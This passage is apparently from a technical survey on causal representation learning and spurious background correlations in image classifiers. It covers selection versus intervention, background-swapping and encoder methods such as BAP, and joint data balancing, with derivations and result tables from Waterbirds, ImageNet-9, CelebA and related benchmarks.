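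- If we select the winter and summer pictures with that brightness and imagine changing the season in those same scenes, the background changes too. The object is 3 units brighter in summer than in winter.
- If we set the season first and then select the pictures with that brightness, the background is the same in both seasons. The object is only 1 unit brighter in summer.

Chen and colleagues therefore mark all causes of the selection variable as unsuitable for intervention in the new model. They also prove that, in general, no ordinary SCM can reproduce all the interventional distributions of a selected population.

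For the 1,000 photographs, the bright subset gives us a usable model for do(large) if brightness causes size, but not if size causes brightness. We can use the method to decide what to do once we know what causes the background, but we can't find those causes by selecting images.

### Does identification need causal assumptions?

According to Yao and colleagues, finding the arrows between factors often requires causal assumptions, but identifying the factors doesn't. Some video methods, for example, describe a change between frames as an intervention, although other factors also change under the system's normal dynamics. These methods can still identify factors because the way those factors develop from frame to frame stays the same.

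Whether selected data can replace interventional data depends on what a method needs to stay the same. In the fixed-background subset, the background has the same value in every image, and selection guarantees this as well as an intervention does. Other methods need some factors to have the same distribution before and after an intervention. If size causes brightness, do(bright) leaves the share of large objects at 50 percent, but selecting bright images raises it to 60 percent, so a method that assumes the distribution of size is unchanged would be wrong about the selected data.

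Yao and colleagues also applied their approach to data from ecological experiments and obtained better estimates of treatment effects. A representation learned from a non-causal property can therefore help answer a causal question, though in this case the intervention came from the experiment.

### When could a causal claim be wrong?

Jørgensen and colleagues ask what would count as evidence against a learned causal model. Their paper opens with a dialogue in which Sofia claims that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he has also intervened on A. He tries again and gets the predicted distribution, which Sofia takes as confirmation.

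Her reasoning is circular. She accepts an action as an intervention on B only if it leaves A unchanged, so no result could contradict her claim that intervening on B leaves A unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this way of classifying actions, every causal model that fits the observational data also passes every interventional test.

They then consider four rules that seem reasonable:

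- If an action has the same result as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions with different results.
- Whether an action counts as a certain intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies the graph doesn't allow isn't an intervention.

Only the circular classification follows all four rules, so we have to give up at least one rule to make a causal model testable. One option is to assume that each action changes only one variable's mechanism. An action that makes every background bright then counts as do(bright), even if other things change in ways the model didn't predict. Such changes would be evidence against the model.

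If we treat selection as an action, the model we reject depends on which variable we select by. The bright subset contains 60 percent large objects, but the model in which size causes brightness predicts 50 percent under do(bright), so we would reject that model. The subset of large objects contains 60 percent bright backgrounds, but the model in which brightness causes size predicts 50 percent under do(large), so we would reject that model too. Someone who selected only by brightness would reject the first model and keep the second, even if the first was true.

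Jørgensen and colleagues construct a similar case with the same percentages. In our terms, size causes brightness, but four carefully chosen actions change both factors together. Two of these actions produce exactly the distributions of the bright and dark subsets. If we assume that each action changes only one factor, the model in which brightness causes size passes every test and the true model fails.

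The practical solution is to know how the data were produced. We don't count filtering an archive as an intervention because we know it doesn't change the scenes, but that knowledge doesn't come from the pictures.

Even a model identified from real interventions can mispredict the effects of other actions. In another example, Jørgensen and colleagues assume that A causes B and that a method learns from two interventions, one on each variable. The method identifies both variables up to order and scale. A third action, absent from the training data, raises the average of both A and B to 1. Someone who looks only at A could mistake this action for the training intervention on A, for which the model predicts that B will average 0.5. To rule out such errors, we need assumptions about every action someone might take, including those absent from the data.

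### A test with real light

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a physical system with five known factors. The system, a light tunnel, is a long chamber with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several light sensors. The factors are the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the two filters. Different settings give different images, and an ordinary network trained with the correct answers can recover all five factors from a photograph.

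The team also trained a small network to simulate the tunnel's images without noise. If a method works on the simulated images but fails on the real ones, it probably fails because of how the real images form.

The contrastive method compares data from different interventions. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 without an intervention and 10,000 for an intervention on each factor. On simulated images, the mean correlation with the true factors was 89 out of 100, and the estimated causal graph differed from the true one by 2 arrows. On real images, the correlation was 28.5, the graph differed by 7.6 arrows on average, and the five runs produced very different graphs. The method assumes that the same factors always give the same image, which isn't true of a real camera.

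The multiview method is meant to find factors that affect two kinds of measurement at once. It recovered the lamp's colour from the camera images and light sensors together. It didn't recover the filter angles from the images and angle sensors, although the angle sensors measure them almost perfectly. The part of the network that processed the images had failed to pick up the angles. Results were about the same on simulated images.

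CITRIS uses sequences of images and a record of which factor someone changed at each step. On real images, the coordinates assigned to each factor explained only 9 percent of its variance on average, compared with 12 percent on simulated images.

Gamella and colleagues can't say whether the multiview method and CITRIS failed because of wrong assumptions or training difficulties. They adjusted the settings extensively, reproduced earlier experiments and consulted the developers of the first two methods, so a simple programming error is unlikely.

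The experiment tests only how factors turn into images. The team chose the causal relations between the factors and set the values by computer, so the experiment doesn't show whether such relations hold in nature. It also doesn't test selected subsets. But the contrastive method was given data from a real intervention on every factor, which is more causal information than any selected subset provides, and it still couldn't recover the causal arrows between factors from real photographs.

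## What does a classifier learn when the background is fixed, and when it is varied?

Training on a single background removes the shortcut from the training set but doesn't teach a classifier to ignore backgrounds. How the classifier responds to a new background then depends on factors such as the mix of classes and its initial weights.

### One background in a linear model

Suppose a model predicts a target y from two numbers, an object feature s and a background feature b:

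ŷ = w_s·s + w_b·b + c.

We measure s so that it averages zero over the training set, and call the target's average m. If every training picture has the background b0, the last two terms always add up to the same number, w_b·b0 + c. The data fix this sum at m but don't determine how it splits between w_b·b0 and c. A model with w_b = 0 and c = m ignores the background, and one with w_b = 10 and c = m − 10·b0 depends on it heavily, but both make the same predictions on every training picture.

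The training procedure therefore chooses between them. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the squared error:

1. The average error is r = w_b·b0 + c − m. The object feature drops out because it averages zero.
2. Each step changes c in proportion to −r, and w_b in proportion to −b0·r.
3. If both start at zero, w_b therefore equals b0·c after every step.
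4. Training ends when w_b·b0 + c = m. Substituting b0·c for w_b gives c = m/(1 + b0²) and w_b = m·b0/(1 + b0²).

With b0 = 1 and m = 1, both w_b and c are 0.5. No linear model is more accurate on the training set. But changing a picture's background to b = −1 lowers the prediction by 1, although the object is the same.

For Waterbirds, we write b = 1 for water and b = −1 for land, and y = 1 for waterbirds and y = −1 for landbirds. The model outputs "waterbird" when ŷ is positive. The first two rows of the table follow from the shares of waterbirds calculated earlier, which were 85.2 percent after selecting the water images and 23.2 percent after pasting water behind every bird.

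| Training set | Average target m | Background weight | Change in ŷ from water to land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected water images | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.70 |
| Water pasted behind every bird | −0.54 | −0.27 | +0.54 |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | −0.54 | 0 | 0 |

After training on the selected images, the model gives a bird whose object term w_s·s is −0.3 a score of 0.4 on water and −0.3 on land, so it classifies the same bird as a waterbird on water and a landbird on land. Pasting water behind every bird is a true intervention, but it has the same weakness. It only changes the sign of the background weight, so water now counts as evidence for a landbird.

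Balancing the two classes would make m zero, and the background weight would then stay at zero if it started there. But many image classifiers start from a network already trained on other photographs, where backgrounds were informative. Suppose that w_b starts at 1 and c at 0, with b0 = 1 and m = 0. Each step changes both by the same amount, so w_b − c remains 1, and training ends at w_b = 0.5 and c = −0.5. Half of the old dependence on backgrounds remains, and further training on this background would not remove it. A penalty on w_b alone would remove it, but a deep network has no single weight for the background, because the same filters respond to feathers and to leaves.

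### Varying the background

Now suppose that b is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of both the object and the label. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

E[(ŷ − y)²] = E[(w_s·s + c − y)²] + w_b².

The cross term vanishes because b averages zero and is independent of everything else. Any nonzero background weight therefore increases the error, whatever the class mix. If w_b starts at 1, gradient descent now shrinks it by the same fraction at every step until it is close to zero. This distinguishes the random assignment in the third row of the table from the two constant backgrounds.

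A background that is independent of the label can still vary with the object feature, and the best model may then use it to correct its estimate of that feature. Pasting backgrounds at random removes both dependencies.

The linear model is too optimistic about new backgrounds, because once it learns a zero weight from two backgrounds, it ignores all others too. A deep network may learn to ignore lakes and forests but still respond to a car park, so it needs training pictures with a wide range of backgrounds.

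### Nine classes and eight versions of each picture

The standard experiment on this question dates from 2020. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, took pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sorted them into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. They called the result ImageNet-9. They then made seven edited versions of it:

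- In three versions, only the background remains. The team covered the object's bounding box with black, filled the box with strips of the surrounding background, or blacked out the object's outline.
- One version shows only the object, on black.
- Three versions show the object on the background of another picture. The other picture comes from the same class, from a random class, or always from the next class in a fixed order.

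Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40 to 50 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 11 percent by guessing. For about 35 percent of the test pictures, a network trained on the original photographs was right on the original but wrong when the object was placed on a random background.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on each version and tested it on all the others. The table gives the accuracy in percent for five of these networks. The test pictures in the last column contain no object, and the correct answer is the class of the picture the background came from.

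| Backgrounds in training | Test: black | Test: same class | Test: random class | Test: original photographs | Test: background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 86.0 | 40.5 |
| Same class | 61.7 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 75.0 | 41.6 |
| Next class | 59.6 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Random class | 74.9 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 14.6 |
| Black | 84.2 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 22.6 |

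The network in the last row, trained with a constant black background, was right on 84.2 percent of test pictures with black backgrounds but on only 35.9 percent of those with random ones. On random backgrounds, it did worse than the network trained on the original photographs, which had learned to use backgrounds as a shortcut. The class mix can't explain this, because every class had the same number of pictures. Black corresponds to b0 = 0 in the linear model, where the background weight never changes during training. A deep network starts with random weights, and black pixels provide no training signal that would reduce its response to grass or bricks. It also gets no training in finding objects in cluttered scenes, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

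The network trained on random backgrounds had an accuracy of 71 to 75 percent on every test set that contained the object, and backgrounds alone were nearly useless to it. The "next class" row shows that backgrounds have to be independent of the label, not just different from the usual ones. That network learned the new association between label and background, so it was right less often than chance when it saw only a background.

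Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0 to 73.2 percent. Most of this loss seems to come from cutting and pasting the objects rather than from removing the background as a clue, because the network trained on the pictures in the "same class" row, which kept that clue, still reached only 75.0 percent. The software that cut out the objects made mistakes, and people checked its work only in the test set.

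Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. A common measure is the drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds, which was 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet-trained networks of 2020. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports a drop of 11 points, from 91.0 to 79.8 percent, for an encoder trained on images and text. This was the smallest drop in the paper's comparison. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports larger drops for networks with advanced pretraining, such as DINOv2, than for standard networks trained only on ImageNet.

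In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on eight kinds of animals and vehicles pasted onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest backgrounds. Compared with a plain grey background, clouds lowered their accuracy on airplanes by 4 points, while buildings lowered it by 51. Accuracy on dogs hardly changed with any background. Li then tested the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, unchanged, on the other half of the classifiers with new photographs. Accuracy was 43.7 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for random assignments of the same backgrounds.

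Pasting alone can cause a classifier to make errors, so Li also pasted each object back onto its own background. The comparison includes only the 14 held-out classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by at most 8 out of 800 in this control. The remaining drop of 6.6 points is therefore good evidence that the backgrounds themselves affect accuracy.

### Three ways to change the background

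Researchers have tried for years to vary backgrounds artificially. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, used an image generator that produces pictures of any requested class. Sampling directly from such a generator would reproduce the bias of its training data, so they shifted its internal settings in directions that change the viewpoint or the scene, using the same shifts for every class. This weakened the association between scene and label. The resulting classifier reached 39.3 percent accuracy on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, over 9 points above the published benchmark.

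The distinction still matters with newer generators. *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification* (2026) describes a method for generating extra training images when real ones are scarce. The method makes the scenes more diverse but isn't designed to separate label from background. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and background where the model does worst) rose only from 41.5 to 41.9 percent with this method.

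Three methods from 2026 aim directly at the background.

Roder and Schweighofer's random pasting method pastes objects onto backgrounds from other training pictures. To train the network that finds the objects, one person spent a little over four hours marking which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contained the bird in 287 Waterbirds pictures, about 6 percent of the training set. During training, the method also rotates, resizes and moves the birds.

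The method doesn't need background labels. It picks a class at random, then a background from the pictures of that class. Since waterbirds mostly appear on water, this gives roughly equal numbers of water and land scenes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.0 percent, compared with 74.9 percent for ordinary training.

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) use existing software to outline the object in a picture and a diffusion model to paint a new scene around it. They make versions of each Waterbirds picture with ocean, lake, mountain and forest backgrounds. The network first learns to give similar representations to pictures of the same object in different scenes, and dissimilar ones to pictures of different objects. It then learns the labels, with extra weight on the groups where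 it does badly.

The new method's worst-group accuracy was 92.5 percent on Waterbirds and 87.4 percent on NICO++, where the task was to tell foxes from wolves in settings absent from training. Ordinary training reached 70.8 and 74.9 percent. The best existing methods in the comparison reached 92.4 and 87.3 percent, so the new method has no clear advantage over them on these two datasets. The first training stage did help, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6 percent when Yadav and colleagues left it out and simply trained on the generated pictures.

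**Changing the encoder.** Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, work with CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used encoders trained to match images with text. They found that the representation of an object in a scene is close to the sum of two vectors, one for the object alone and one for the background alone. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. The method, called BAP, uses this in two steps:

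1. It pastes an object onto K random backgrounds and averages the K representations. The object's part is the same in all of them, while the backgrounds' parts average out. What remains of their random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The average is the object's anchor.
2. It trains the encoder to map the object to its anchor whatever background it appears on.

The anchor still contains the average of all backgrounds, but this average is the same for every object, so it can't help predict the label. Afterwards, anyone can train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output without further editing. The encoder can also help with related tasks. After training on cars, buses and other vehicles, but not trucks or motorbikes, it was better at telling cars from trucks and bikes from motorbikes in real photographs.

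### When every waterbird is on water

The advantage of editing is greatest when label and background always agree. Suppose we remove the exceptional 5 percent from Waterbirds, so that all waterbirds are on water and all landbirds are on land. Selecting the water pictures now gives only waterbirds, and a classifier trained on them can predict "waterbird" every time without using any features of the bird. Reweighting can't help either, because it needs both labels to appear on the same background, and there are no longer any pictures of landbirds on water to give more weight to.

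Training on all the pictures doesn't separate the effect of the bird from that of the background, because the two always match. In the linear model, let the bird feature s and the label y both be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Backgrounds fill most of the picture, so let the background feature b be twice as large, 2 for water and −2 for land. Fitting the data then requires only that w_s + 2·w_b = 1. Gradient descent from zero changes w_b twice as fast as w_s and ends at w_s = 0.2 and w_b = 0.4. A landbird on water gets a score of −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the model classifies it as a waterbird.

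Editing creates the missing pictures, and once landbirds appear on water as often as on land, the best weights are w_s = 1 and w_b = 0. Editing relies on information that the labels don't contain, namely the birds' outlines, marked by a person or by segmentation software trained on hand-marked outlines, and the assumption that whatever lies outside them is irrelevant to the answer.

The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds, with and without the exceptions. The first four rows come from Roder and Schweighofer and the last four from Zaazou and Thomas.

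| Method | 5 percent exceptions | No exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Extra weight on the worst group | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| CLIP, unchanged | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| CLIP after BAP | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| SigLIP 2, unchanged | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| SigLIP 2 after BAP | 93.2 | 92.7 |

When the training set has no exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background, the methods that rely on existing pictures score below 50 percent on their worst group, while background swapping and BAP lose at most about 1 point. An older editing method, which needs a detailed outline of every object in the training set, reached 79.1 percent.

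To check how much of their gain came from random backgrounds alone, Zaazou and Thomas trained another copy of CLIP on the same edited pictures, but with ordinary class labels instead of anchors. When the original training data had no exceptions, this copy's worst-group accuracy was 71.4 percent, compared with 24.5 for unchanged CLIP and 91.8 after BAP. The varied backgrounds therefore account for most of the improvement, and the anchors for the rest.

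In the version of MetaShift that Yadav and colleagues used, class and background are perfectly correlated in the training photographs. Cats appear only with sofas and beds, and dogs only with benches and bikes. In the test photographs, both appear with shelves. Editing raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3 percent with ordinary training to 81.7 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for the best competing method, but it didn't solve the problem entirely.

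Spawrious is a set of computer-generated dog images. In its hardest version, the breeds exchange backgrounds between training and test. Background swapping reached only 64.3 percent accuracy on this version, compared with 51.3 percent for ordinary training. CLIP, with no training on the task, scored 79.9 percent, probably because it had already seen so many dogs.

### Bad outlines and visible edges

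Editing the background depends on knowing where the object ends. On a set of computer-generated vehicles, background swapping reached 87.2 percent worst-group accuracy with its own outlines and 90.1 percent with better ones. Roder and Schweighofer also found that including a little background around the bird did almost no harm, but marking only the squares of the image that the bird filled completely lowered accuracy sharply.

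Zaazou and Thomas found the opposite order for CLIP. Worst-group accuracy was 91.6 percent with perfect outlines, 90.5 percent when they trimmed the edges of the birds, 89.9 percent when they left a margin of background, and 82.5 percent when they used rectangles. The order may differ because BAP takes its new backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes, while background swapping takes them from the bird pictures themselves. In background swapping, a wing that the outline misses stays in the background and can end up behind another bird.

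How the method fills the hole left by removing a bird matters less. Using the average colour of the surroundings was about 2 points worse than using a neural network designed to fill such holes.

Cut-out objects can have visible edges, and their lighting may not match the scene. These artefacts don't predict the label if every class gets the same treatment, but if someone edited only the landbirds, rough edges would become a new shortcut for the classifier. Yadav and colleagues blur the edges to make them less visible.

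Waterbirds is a poor test for such problems because its images, including the test set, are birds pasted onto scenes. A method that trains on similar composites has an advantage it wouldn't have with ordinary photographs. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2 percent. On real photographs of two pairs of similar bird species, it was 11.7 and 7.1 percent. With proper anchors, BAP beat the unchanged encoders by more than 10 points on those photographs, which is stronger evidence for BAP than any of the Waterbirds scores.

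Some edits fail. Adding four new scenes for each of MetaShift's 1,123 training pictures should have brought the total to 5,615, but Yadav and colleagues removed the pictures in which a detector couldn't find the animal, leaving 4,003. This is sensible quality control but also a form of conditioning. Whether the detector finds a cat depends on both the cat and the scene, so removing pictures this way can link the two again. For example, if small cats are hard to find in a busy street, the remaining street pictures will show mostly large ones. Yadav and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

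### Implausible scenes and lost context

Random pasting produces unrealistic scenes, such as an albatross in a forest or a bird floating above the ground at an angle. This didn't lower average accuracy in Roder and Schweighofer's tests, but they warn that it could cause unexpected errors in safety-critical uses. Their method also doesn't remove shortcuts in the object itself, such as the sunlight on the PlantVillage leaves.

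Another approach avoids strange scenes by keeping the background constant in both training and use. The network trained on black backgrounds did well on ImageNet-9 as long as the test backgrounds were also black. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* describes a model that finds the object on its own and masks the rest. The model's accuracy on ImageNet-9 differed by only 2.4 points between same-class and random backgrounds.

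Masking the background works better when it is done before the model processes the picture. On a bird dataset similar to Waterbirds, the model that masked first reached 86.2 percent, while models that masked only after processing the whole picture reached about 76 percent, even with perfect outlines. By then, information about the background had presumably spread to the parts of the representation that describe the bird. But masking requires a good outline for every new picture, whereas background swapping needs outlines only for training.

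BAP makes an encoder so insensitive to the background that it can hardly recognise places any more, which is a drawback when the background is sometimes useful. After BAP training on birds, CLIP's accuracy fell from 93 to 0 percent on classrooms, from 92 to 1 percent on canyons and from 92 to 2 percent on attics. Its accuracy on igloos, which look more like objects than scenes, fell only from 93 to 81 percent.

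## Does balancing backgrounds across classes remove the spurious correlation?

If an archive contains a few landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, we can give these pictures more weight in training instead of editing backgrounds. Joint balancing weights the pictures so that every background has the same mix of classes, which makes label and background statistically independent in the training data. A classifier trained on the balanced data may still use the background, depending on the process that produced the pictures.

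### Pooling the fixed-background subsets

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, write X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the factor that shouldn't matter, such as the type of background. If the collected data follow the distribution P, the jointly balanced distribution is

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

The fraction is the weight of an image. It is greater than 1 for combinations of label and background that are rarer than they would be under independence. Since P(X, Y, Z) equals P(X | Y, Z) · P(Y, Z), the formula simplifies to

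Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z) · P(Y) · P(Z).

We can therefore build Q from fixed-background subsets:

1. Divide the images by background.
2. Within each subset, weight the classes so that they have the same shares as in the whole collection.
3. Pool the subsets again, each with its original share of the images.

For Waterbirds, this gives the following weights.

| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted number |
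|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 953 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 825 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

Waterbirds now make up 23.2 percent of the pictures on each background. Causal bootstrapping gives the same weights if we treat the label as the measured confounder and then pool the backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, where only the label influenced the type of background, Q is also the distribution we would get by randomly assigning land backgrounds to 74 percent of the birds.

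The weighted data depend heavily on a few pictures. The 56 waterbirds on land carry 74 percent of the total waterbird weight. By the rule of thumb we used for the bear archive, the 1,113 weighted waterbirds are equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones.

Discarding images avoids large weights but wastes data. If the groups are the same size, we can keep only 56 images from each, or 224 of 4,795. Each class and each background then makes up half the data, which the formula for Q does not require. If we kept the original shares of classes and backgrounds, we would have about 326 images, including all 56 waterbirds on land but only 20 waterbirds on water.

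Weighting keeps every image, but a large network can memorise the few images with high weights. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that on several datasets, networks trained with group or class weights performed worse as training went on, so they also reported results with early stopping.

Balancing the classes alone does not remove the correlation between bird and background. If waterbirds and landbirds had equal total weight, about 95 percent of each class would still appear on its usual background, and the share of waterbirds among the water pictures would rise from 85.2 to 95.0 percent. Schrouff and colleagues also prove that balancing classes can make the backgrounds less even. If a quarter of all pictures show waterbirds, always on water, and a third of the landbirds are also on water, then half of all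 pictures have a water background. Balancing the classes raises that share to two thirds.

### What the causal graph must look like

Schrouff and colleagues divide the image into three parts. The object part is connected with the label but not the background, and the background part is connected with the background but not the label. The entangled part depends on both, like the colour of a bear's fur if it varies with species and surroundings. This division is a theoretical tool, and we can't determine the parts from a picture.

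They call a model risk-invariant if its average error stays the same no matter how strongly the label and background are associated. Formally, P(Z | Y) can vary freely, while P(Y) and P(X | Y, Z) stay fixed.

According to their Proposition 4.2, the model with the lowest error on Q is risk-invariant if Q meets two conditions. First, among images with the same label, the object part must be independent of the background. Second, given the object part, the rest of the image must contain no further information about the label.

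Corollary 4.3 gives conditions on the original data instead, which we can check against a causal graph. Let O be the object part and R the rest of the image. It is enough that

- O is independent of Z given Y, and
- R is independent of Y and O given Z.

The proof is short. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given the image is proportional to

Σ_z P(o, r | y, z) P(y) P(z) = P(o | y) P(y) · Σ_z P(r | z) P(z).

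The sum on the right is the same for every label, so it drops out when we compare labels, and the best prediction depends only on the object. Without balancing, the sum would contain P(z | y) instead of P(z), so it would differ between waterbirds and landbirds, and a classifier could exploit the difference.

Schrouff and colleagues also call this model optimal for every strength of association. The proof shows only that no other model has a lower worst-case error. If waterbirds are still mostly on water in the images we classify, a model that uses the background can be more accurate.

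They examine four types of causal graph. In each, a hidden common cause links label and background.

| Causal graph | Risk-invariant after balancing? | Optimal after balancing? |
|---|---|---|
| The label influences the object part, and the background influences the background part | Yes | Yes |
| The object part influences the label | Yes | No |
| A further factor varies with both label and background and influences the image | No | No |
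| Label and background influence the same part of the image | No | No |

Waterbirds resembles the graph in the top row, except that the label influences the background directly. The corollary's conditions hold approximately, because the birds and backgrounds come from different photographs and the backgrounds were chosen by type.

### Digits under coloured noise

To test the theory, Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. They replaced the top of each picture with red or blue noise, which served as the background. In the confounded training set, the colour strongly predicted the label. The table gives results on test pictures in which it didn't, and includes two versions of the experiment in which balancing should fail. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the background factor, for which guessing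 would score 0.5.

| Training set | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.717 | 0.380 | 0.996 |
| Balanced | 0.880 | 0.836 | 0.486 |
| Balanced, with a second correlated factor | 0.647 | 0.555 | 0.665 |
| Balanced, with entangled colour | 0.672 | 0.000 | 0.881 |

In the simple case, balancing worked as the theory predicts. Worst-group accuracy more than doubled, and the probe could no longer recover the colour from the representation. The network had apparently stopped computing the colour, even though it was clearly visible in every picture.

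The second correlated factor was a green cross at the top left or top right. The team balanced label and colour but ignored the cross, so the network could still use it. Similarly, if waterbird photographs are also sunnier than landbird photographs, balancing land and water backgrounds leaves sunshine as a clue. We could balance sunshine too, but each added factor makes overlap harder to achieve.

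In the entangled version, the noise colour depended on both the label and the background factor, each coded as 0 or 1. The noise had one colour if both were 0 and a second colour if either was 1. Label and factor were independent in the balanced data, but the first colour appeared only with label 0. If the test colours followed the background factor alone, a network that had learned to predict label 0 from the first colour would misclassify every picture with label 1 in that colour. This would explain the worst-group accuracy of zero. It would also explain why overall accuracy was still 0.672, because the network could classify the digit by its shape when the noise had the second colour.

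The same thing could happen with real animals. Suppose fur looks white if the animal is a polar bear or has snow on it, and we balance polar bears and brown bears across scenes with and without snowfall. Then two thirds of the animals that look white are polar bears. A classifier that relies on fur colour gives every animal in the snow a probability of 2/3 of being a polar bear, including the brown bears. It gives brown bears a probability of 0 when there is no snow.

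### Blond hair

Schrouff and colleagues also tried balancing on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair regardless of perceived gender. About half of the people not labelled male have blond hair, compared with 7 percent of those labelled male. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67, still well below the accuracy of 0.84 over all groups. The gender probe's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.71.

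A face shows signs of gender whatever the hair colour, and a network can represent these signs without using them to classify hair. The gap in accuracy is therefore better evidence than the probe that a problem remains.

Schrouff and colleagues looked for the cause by trying other remedies. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 0.73 but left the probe at 0.74. Adding a penalty for dependence on gender, without balancing, lowered worst-group accuracy to 0.15. A similar penalty also failed badly in the digit experiments when there was a second correlated factor, so they suspect there is a second factor here too. This diagnosis is tentative because they found no single attribute that correlated strongly with hair colour in the balanced data, and the test set had only 400 pictures.

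### Why balancing differs from deleting an arrow

Balanced data can contain dependencies that the causal graph rules out once the unwanted path between label and background is deleted. Balancing is therefore not equivalent, in general, to deleting that path and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged (Proposition 5.1).

This happens when the features cause the label. Suppose a website has 1,000 photographs, each labeled by whether viewers liked it. Sharpness makes viewers like a photograph. Popular photographers get more likes and post more sunsets, so popularity is a hidden common cause of the label and the background. Sharpness is independent of whether the photograph shows a sunset.

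| | Sunset | Liked | No sunset | Liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 250 | 225 | 250 | 125 |
| Blurred | 250 | 125 | 250 | 25 |

Balancing likes and sunsets gives a weight of 1.67 to liked pictures without a sunset and disliked pictures with one, and a weight of 0.71 to the rest. Most of the liked pictures without a sunset are sharp, since people had to like them for some other reason, and most of the disliked sunsets are blurred. After weighting, 60 percent of the pictures without a sunset are sharp, and 40 percent of the sunsets are. Deleting the arrow from popularity to sunsets would have left both figures at 50 percent.

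The label is a collider here, because sharpness and popularity both influence it. The weights depend on the label, so applying them is similar to conditioning on it. In Waterbirds, the label causes the bird's appearance rather than resulting from it, so balancing doesn't create this problem.

The new dependence matters if we also add an independence penalty, a term in the training loss that grows when the model's outputs are distributed differently on different backgrounds. On the original website data, a model that uses only sharpness incurs no penalty, because sharp pictures are equally common with and without sunsets. On the balanced data, the same model gives higher scores to pictures without a sunset, so the penalty pushes it away from the right answer. The model can reduce the penalty by ignoring some of the sharpness information or by using the background to cancel the difference.

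Schrouff and colleagues observed this effect in a language model that predicted from a product review's text whether readers would find it helpful. They added "xxxx" or "yyyy" to the end of common words such as "the", so that the ending was associated with helpfulness. With a strong enough penalty on the original data, accuracy was nearly the same regardless of the strength of this association in the test data. On the balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy vary more with the association, and accuracy was lower overall.

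Balancing without a penalty helped with the reviews. On test data without the association, the jointly balanced model had a worst-group accuracy of 0.40, compared with 0.09 for a model trained on balanced classes only. Schrouff and colleagues consider the accompanying drop in accuracy, from 0.66 to 0.57, large. But they measured each model on its own training distribution, where the class-balanced model could use the word endings. On the test data without the association, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate, at 0.58 compared with 0.56.

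If the label causes the features, as it does for animals, the penalty should compare only pictures with the same label. Balancing doesn't interfere with this version of the penalty. Adding it to balancing markedly improved worst-group accuracy on the entangled digits but made little difference in the simple case. With a second correlated factor, adding it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network relied on the cross alone.

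### Is it enough to balance the last layer?

Even if the causal graph meets the conditions, the network still has to learn a representation from which its last layer can remove the background, and balanced data don't guarantee that it will. But if an ordinary network already represents the object well, it may not need full retraining.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same kind of network on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on birds in natural scenes and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

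| Training pictures | Test: natural scenes | Test: grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent on the usual background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 percent on the usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 percent on the usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| All on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

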